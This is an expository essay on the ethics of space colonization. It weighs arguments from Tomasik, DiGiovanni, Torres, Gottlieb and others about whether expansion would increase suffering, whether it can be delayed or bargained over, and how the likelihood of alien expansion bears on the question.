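The weakest step concerns the minds that powerful agents would use as tools. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that if these agents did not care about the minds' welfare, their effects on it would be random and average out to zero. A reader objected that the effects of indifference to chickens have not averaged out to zero. Farmers confine them in crowded sheds where disease spreads, and breeders have selected for productivity in ways that cause chronic pain, though hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer. Shulman's *Breeding happier animals* (2012) argues that ordinary breeding could already reduce such suffering. One of the two authors conceded that this part of their case was speculative and that others could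 easily reach a different conclusion.

Some optimists reply that people are lazy rather than cruel. They expect technology to keep making suffering easier to avoid, and they think the most efficient way to do a task will seldom involve any. Lab-grown meat may turn out to be an example. But Tomasik describes an AI that can motivate its components equally well with pleasure or discomfort, and in that case efficiency gives no reason to avoid suffering. In a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni noted that anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. DiGiovanni expects a similar failure with artificial minds, which are even stranger to us than animals are.

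DiGiovanni also doubted that shared values would be enough. A civilization that survives and spreads probably likes existence and wants more of it, so its efforts to help others may include creating many new lives, some of them terrible. This affects Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate about suffering that may already exist elsewhere in the universe. They assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic projects as on projects with the opposite aim, and found that humanity would relieve more suffering than it created. DiGiovanni thought the ratio was 10 to 1 at most. With their other numbers unchanged, humanity would then create more suffering than it relieved. Nobody has evidence that could settle which ratio is more accurate.

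A further objection is that happiness may be harder to create than misery. Many people think that a good life requires several things together, such as pleasure, knowledge, freedom and friendship, while severe pain is terrible by itself. DiGiovanni quoted the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure would be good but not very good, and a world of intense pain would be very bad. If this view is right, a future that lacks one part of a good life could have little value but just as much suffering. But a complicated goal need not take many more resources to achieve. In Shulman's example, describing the goal takes a little extra storage, and a rich life might need more careful design than simple pleasure but not much more energy.

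William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, raised a related doubt in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025). He argued that a civilization could survive, become rich and free, and still achieve only a small part of the good it could have done, because one lasting moral mistake might lose most of it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while guaranteeing the best future if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill is mainly concerned with value that people would miss. A civilization that achieves 10% of the best feasible value might contain no suffering, so his argument weakens the optimists' claim about how much happiness to expect without supporting Tomasik's claim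 that suffering would increase.

### Leaving the decision to descendants

Someone unsure whether expansion would be good may still want humanity to survive, because later generations will know more and can refrain from expanding if they conclude that it is harmful. Extinction would remove that choice. Economists and philosophers call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Tomasik objects that option value depends on descendants choosing well, and he expects they would often choose badly. He sees some appeal in a future devoted to moral reflection. People could consider every argument philosophers have made and experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions to judge how bad it is. If the case for prioritizing suffering were the most convincing, they would come to see that. But in the past, power has gone to those best at seizing it, and Tomasik thinks someone may well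 take over the future without consulting anyone.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz were more optimistic about the future and still found the option value modest. Descendants could use the option not to colonize only if they understood the consequences better than we do, had good enough values to act on that understanding, and resisted strong economic incentives to expand. They would also have to coordinate so well that nobody launched a colonizing probe. People that wise and unselfish would probably colonize space humanely anyway, so they would prevent comparatively little harm by staying home. Indifferent or malicious agents would control the worst futures, and they would not choose to stay home. In one calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the value of the future a 90% range from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, and calculated the option's value as 0.07.

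DiGiovanni pointed out that the option also becomes harder to use once expansion has begun, because descendants who changed their minds would have to halt something already spreading. Shulman suggested that probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders, which would make a recall possible if the people launching them thought to include it.

### How much happiness would be enough

Tomasik once accepted that, by most people's judgments, the future's expected happiness is 2 to 50 times its expected suffering. He called those judgments "insane" because they imply that a few days or weeks of good life could make up for a minute of medieval torture. By his own standards, he considered the future almost certain to be bad in expectation.

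His remarks allow a rough comparison of his exchange rate between happiness and suffering with most people's. If one unit of suffering is the amount that most people think one unit of happiness can balance, their rate is 1. If they would accept a minute of torture in return for two weeks of good life, and Tomasik would want at least a thousand years, his rate is about 26,000. It would be higher if he wanted several thousand years, and it might be much lower for milder pain.

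The table applies the formula H − r × S to futures with one unit of suffering. The first two columns of results use the ends of Tomasik's range. The third uses 1,000 because, in reply to Shulman's December 2012 rebuttal, he wrote that the expected amounts of happiness and suffering were probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other. The last gives the results for an extreme optimist who expects a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

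| Exchange rate | H/S = 2 | H/S = 50 | H/S = 1,000 | H/S = 1,000,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +1 | +49 | +999 | +999,999 |
| 10 | −8 | +40 | +990 | +999,990 |
| 100 | −98 | −50 | +900 | +999,900 |
| 26,000 | −25,998 | −25,950 | −25,000 | +974,000 |

If two people both expect a ratio of 50 but have exchange rates of 10 and 100, they disagree only about morality, so better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement. They would disagree only about the facts if they shared an exchange rate of 10 but expected ratios of 2 and 50. The last column shows that facts could in principle matter even to someone with Tomasik's values, since at a million to one he too should welcome the future. Only people who think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject the future at every ratio.

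In practice, facts and values are harder to separate. Shulman acknowledged that measuring pleasure and pain involves moral premises, and Tomasik's range of 2 to 50 depends on the trades ordinary people would accept. If Knutsson is right that nobody has defined a unit independent of such trades, someone who gives a ratio of 50 is partly stating a moral judgment.

DiGiovanni's case for giving suffering more weight relies on the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has a billion people, each with 100 units of happiness and no suffering. In a second world, ten billion people each have 100 units of suffering and two trillion others each have one unit of happiness. The first world's total is 100 billion. The second's is 2 trillion minus 1 trillion, or 1 trillion, so a classical utilitarian must prefer the second. Counting each unit of suffering as equal to 100 units of happiness would reverse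 this verdict, but increasing the number of slightly happy people to 200 trillion would restore it. Because enough slightly happy people can outweigh the suffering at any finite exchange rate, DiGiovanni favors views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering.

Such views also have implications that many people find hard to accept. One person in agony could make an otherwise perfect galaxy worse than an empty one. There must also be a point at which a slight increase in pain means that happiness can no longer outweigh it. DiGiovanni replies that the usual argument against such a point relies on small steps that each seem reasonable, and that reasoning of the same form can lead a person to give up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

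## Whether to stop expansion, bargain over it or expand before aliens do

If space colonization would probably add suffering, preventing it may seem the obvious response. The philosopher Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, came close to recommending this in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, but for a different reason. Torres expects civilizations scattered through space to fight wars that no authority could prevent. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), quotes Torres's conclusion that we should regard "every second of delayed colonization" as "immensely desirable".

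### War between colonies

Torres summarized the argument in Nautilus. People who settle different planets would gradually become different species, partly through natural selection but mostly through technology that alters bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and political systems would diverge too. They would struggle to understand one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others could feel pain.

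Such distrust can lead to war even between peaceful neighbours. If one colony arms itself for defence, the next cannot be sure that the weapons are defensive, so it arms too. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Within a country, people escape it by giving a government a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres argues that distance makes this impossible in space. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the star Gliese 581, which is about 20 light-years away, and Earth would wait another 20 years for news of its arrival. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because among billions of species a victim might not know whom to retaliate against. A colony that feared a future attack would then have a reason to strike first.

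If the colonies lived in peace forever, Torres's main objection would disappear, but Tomasik would still expect suffering to grow with the number of minds that colonists ran on energy from stars. The two also differ about the worst outcome. Torres warns that colonization could make the annihilation of humanity more likely, but a war that left nobody alive would also end the suffering that concerns Tomasik.

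The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied that natural selection made humans aggressive and that beings who can copy their minds at will need not inherit this trait. This reply is incomplete because the security dilemma can trap parties who have no wish to fight, and Bostrom's scenario of competing uploads shows that selection can continue among minds that copy themselves.

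Ćirković is more convincing on the practical difficulties of interstellar war. An invader would arrive after a long, resource-intensive journey to face defenders with better information and supplies, who could destroy whatever it had come to take. Even if colonists had claimed 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. He also calculates that a weapon to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would need at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and that the stars would then take tens of millions of years to disperse. Danaher adds that isolated colonies with their own resources would have little reason to care about neighbours 200 light-years away, and that a crowded Earth may be more dangerous.

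These replies do little to weaken Tomasik's argument, because colonists could run the most minds in a peaceful galaxy with so much energy that no one needs to fight over it.

Ćirković also objects that Torres treats all colonization alike. Ćirković notes that messages to Mars take minutes, and he compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those that ancient empires coped with. Joseph Gottlieb, a philosopher at Texas Tech University, cites a less optimistic estimate based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. By this estimate, a government can hold together only if a message takes at most about three months to cross its territory and an army about six. A government on Earth could then rule Mars, but not a colony at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, 4.2 light-years away. Torres therefore seems right that no government could span the stars, but that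 is not an argument against settling Mars.

### Whether expansion can wait

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, asks whether colonization would make things worse than they would otherwise be. He mainly responds to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who lists six ways in which expansion could create or worsen catastrophic risks. Gottlieb suspects that his answers also apply to Torres. He argues, for example, that people will probably alter their bodies and minds whether or not they leave Earth, and that distance might make dangerous research safer. Colonists who can deflect asteroids could aim them at Earth, but bases throughout the Solar System could also intercept more of the asteroids that threaten Earth naturally. Gottlieb concedes that colonists with very different values might go to war.

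Gottlieb's treatment of suffering does little to rebut Tomasik's claim. Gottlieb considers it trivially true that colonization would increase suffering, because it would create more beings who can suffer. He counts the result as a catastrophe only if lives are vastly worse overall than they would have been. Suppose that expansion raises the population from 10 billion to 10 trillion and halves the suffering in each life. Total suffering rises 500-fold, but this is not a catastrophe by Gottlieb's definition. He argues that only an implausible exchange rate would make the extra lives a catastrophe in themselves. Tomasik's exchange rate is very high, so the two disagree on a moral question, and Gottlieb's argument gives no evidence that expansion would add less suffering.

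Asked whether we should colonize space, Gottlieb gives a tentative yes, but he sees no need to begin now. Caleb Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that we must wait. According to Peppiatt, we should not take a step now if all of the following are true:

- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe.
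- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- Postponing the step would not sacrifice comparable benefits.

Peppiatt applies this to directed panspermia, to self-sufficient colonies that could expand further, and to the creation of vast biological or digital populations. The argument is compatible with settlement within the Solar System, which he thinks may be easier to govern.

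Bostrom's point that humanity would lose little by waiting gives some support to the last condition. But it assumes that humanity survives the wait, that nobody else takes the space in the meantime, and that everyone waits. A single group could defeat everyone else's restraint by launching probes, and Tomasik doubts that anyone could prevent this without extreme measures.

### Why Tomasik prefers a bargain

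In an essay from 2013 or earlier, Tomasik wrote that if he had a button to prevent post-humans from colonizing the galaxy, and had to decide at once, he would press it. In the same essay, he argued against hostility toward people who work to prevent human extinction. No such button exists, and the ways people can actually influence the future affect its quality as well as the chance of colonization.

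He illustrated this with efforts to prevent nuclear war. He gave a bad colonized future a value of −1 and a good one +1. With probabilities of 70% and 30%, colonization then has an expected value of −0.4. He put the chance that a nuclear winter would permanently halt technology at 0.004. For each such case he assumed 40 nuclear disasters from which civilization would recover, which gives a probability of 0.16. He put the chance of colonization at 0.2 and guessed that avoiding these disasters would make a colonized future 5% less brutal. One way to arrive at 5% is to suppose that nuclear war has a 5% chance of doubling the suffering in that future. The effect of preventing nuclear war is then

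(−0.4 × 0.004) + (0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

The first term is the harm of making colonization more likely, and the second is the gain from a less brutal civilization. Tomasik said he had chosen the numbers to balance, but small changes upset that balance. If avoiding war made the future only 1% less brutal, the harm would be five times the gain. But colonization is certain in the first term whenever technology survives. If the 20% chance applied there too, the gain would be five times the harm.

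On 19 March 2013, Tomasik added a note that he had become less convinced by the essay and more worried that preventing extinction might cause astronomical suffering. About ten years later, in comments on a forum for effective altruists, he said he thought pandemics were more likely than nuclear winter to kill everyone, and he therefore suspected that work to prevent pandemics increases expected suffering. He opposed making pandemics more likely, partly because of the backlash it would cause, but thought it was probably acceptable to encourage donors to support other work instead, such as reducing risks from AI. Supporters of human survival might not regard steering donors away from pandemic prevention as cooperation.

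Tomasik's early essay gives a more general reason to improve a colonized future rather than try to prevent colonization. If colonization has probability p and would cause suffering s, expected suffering is p × s. Lowering p by a small amount d reduces expected suffering by d × s. Reducing the suffering in a colonized future by a fraction 2d reduces it by 2d × p × s, which is more whenever p is above one half. Tomasik assumed for the example that both changes take the same effort. He thought the worst futures could be many times worse than a typical bad one, so work aimed at those might achieve more than work against colonization itself.

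In the current version of his essay, Tomasik argues for bargaining, a position Shulman persuaded him to adopt. He argues that opponents of colonization have only a tiny chance of stopping it, since the people who continue to develop the technology will end up with most of the power and will tend to be those who want to expand. A deal would prevent less suffering but is more likely to succeed. For instance, a 20% chance of preventing 5% of the suffering would be ten times better in expectation than a 0.1% chance of preventing all of it. Tomasik adds that a deal would also be better for opponents if he is wrong and expansion reduces suffering, because they would not have blocked it.

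He also fears that hostility would discredit concern for suffering. He points out that Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo and that some people associate critics of technology with the Unabomber. Most people already want to prevent suffering, and he does not want them to associate that aim with a despised faction.

His last argument comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who betrays may lose the other's cooperation later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of computer strategies for the repeated game, and the most successful strategies were never the first to betray. Tomasik concludes that people worried about suffering should not be the first to work against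 supporters of colonization, but should be ready to withdraw cooperation temporarily if they get nothing in return.

### What supporters of expansion have reason to concede

The analogy with Axelrod's tournaments is imperfect because players in those games could hurt each other equally. Opponents of colonization may have almost no chance of stopping it. That weakness makes a bargain attractive to Tomasik, but it also means that supporters lose little by ignoring opponents, so he can demand less.

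Supporters of expansion still have some reasons to agree to a deal. Many of them dislike suffering, so they might give up little that they value by promising not to spread wildlife or build suffering subroutines. Suppose that safeguards used 1% of a civilization's energy and halved its suffering. Someone who hoped for a vast, happy future would lose about 1% of the happiness, while someone like Tomasik would gain more than from almost any realistic attempt to stop expansion. Opponents can also offer money, research and political support. Tomasik suggests that two groups of donors who would otherwise fund opposing campaigns could instead fund a project they both value. This is most feasible within a small movement whose members know one another and share institutions.

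Alliances have a drawback for the weaker side. Tomasik worried in 2013 that if he brought four new people into effective altruism, three might prefer the hopeful project of saving the world and only one would join him in focusing on suffering.

A harder problem is that the people who can make a bargain today will not control the probes. Their successors may have different values, and a competitor who never agreed to the safeguards may get there first. Shulman's calculation that extra instructions would hardly slow a probe suggests that colonists could carry safeguards without losing much speed in the race between galaxies. It does not show that they would follow them later, when a more painful way of running a factory or an experiment might use fewer resources. An agreement would need a way to bind AI systems and institutions that do not yet exist.

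### When expanding first would reduce suffering

In both Torres's argument and the button remark, the alternative to expansion is a universe that humans leave alone. Ćirković objects that other species might fill it instead. He adds that if Torres is right about war, an alien faction could easily conquer or destroy a humanity that stayed on Earth.

Tomasik calculated how likely alien expansion would have to be for human expansion to be the better choice. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that humans are more compassionate than most aliens, and scored colonization guided by human values at −0.5 and colonization by aliens at −1. If humans stay home and aliens colonize with probability P, the expected value is −P. If human values were sure to guide expansion, going first would be better whenever P exceeded 0.5.

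But human values may lose control. Let Q be the probability that competition or a rogue AI takes over Earth's expansion, with a result as bad as alien colonization. The value of expanding is then

(−1 × Q) + (−0.5 × (1 − Q)) = −0.5 × (1 + Q)

Expanding is better than staying home only if P > 0.5 × (1 + Q). At Q = 0.5 the threshold is 0.75. Tomasik thought Q might be higher, and at Q = 0.8 the threshold rises to 0.9.

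He then allowed for a rogue AI that is better or worse than ordinary aliens. Let H, a negative number, be the value of colonization by such an AI, and suppose that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With Q = 0.5, expanding is better if

0.5H − 0.25 > P × (0.5H − 0.5)

Doubling both sides and dividing by H − 1, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

P > (H − 0.5) / (H − 1)

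If a rogue AI is three times as bad as typical aliens, H is −3 and the threshold is −3.5 / −4, or 0.875. If a rogue AI causes almost no suffering, the threshold falls to about 0.5. As rogue AIs get worse, the threshold approaches 1, because it matters less whether humans or aliens build them and more whether anyone expands at all.

Tomasik thought it hard to justify a P above 75%, since nobody has seen any sign of aliens. He also questioned the assumption that humans would do better, because humans would more often create minds like ours. And several civilizations competing for the same space might be more dangerous than one. Still, he remained unsure whether human expansion would be bad, and a main reason was that it might prevent something worse.

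It has remained his main reason. In a forum comment from about 2023, he put the odds that colonization from Earth would be bad rather than good at "65% vs 35% or something" for a negative utilitarian, someone who judges outcomes only or mainly by how much suffering they contain. He thought there might be a decent chance that humans could prevent aliens from colonizing, and about a 50% chance that a negative utilitarian would prefer human descendants to those aliens. He explained his caution mostly by how hard it is to be confident about the effects of almost anything, and the comment does not show that he lowered his earlier 70% in response to new evidence.

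### How likely aliens are to expand

Most recent discussion of P starts from the "grabby aliens" model, which Hanson and his colleagues proposed in 2021. According to Vinding's *Silent cosmic rulers* (2024), the model assumes that some civilizations expand widely, visibly change the regions they occupy and immediately prevent new life from arising there.

The evidence for such civilizations is indirect. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so if space stayed open to new life, most civilizations would probably arise much later than ours. Our early arrival is less surprising if expanding aliens will soon fill the universe and prevent later civilizations from arising. We would not see them yet if they were too far away for their light to have reached us. If the model is right, aliens would eventually take most of the space that humans left empty, and P would be close to 1.

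That is a lot to infer from when one species appeared. Walter Barta disputes the inference in a draft paper, *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (2023), arguing against the model based on what observers like us should expect to find. Vinding proposes an alternative in which aliens expand just as widely but remain quiet. An empty-looking sky would then be weak evidence that they are absent. If they already occupied our part of the universe, humans could not get there first, and Tomasik's comparison would no longer apply.

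*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers what would follow if P were effectively 1, meaning that other civilizations would use the resources humanity might claim, whether or not humanity expands. It calls this the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. Part of the case for taking it seriously comes from decision theory, because people who treat their choices as evidence of what their exact copies elsewhere will choose may give more weight to universes with many civilizations.

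In that case, the value of human expansion depends entirely on whether humans would use those resources better than aliens would, a question on which the same work reports little progress. Tomasik assumes they would when he assigns scores of −0.5 to humans and −1 to aliens. If the scores were reversed, so that humans caused twice as much suffering as aliens, staying home would be better even if aliens were certain to come.
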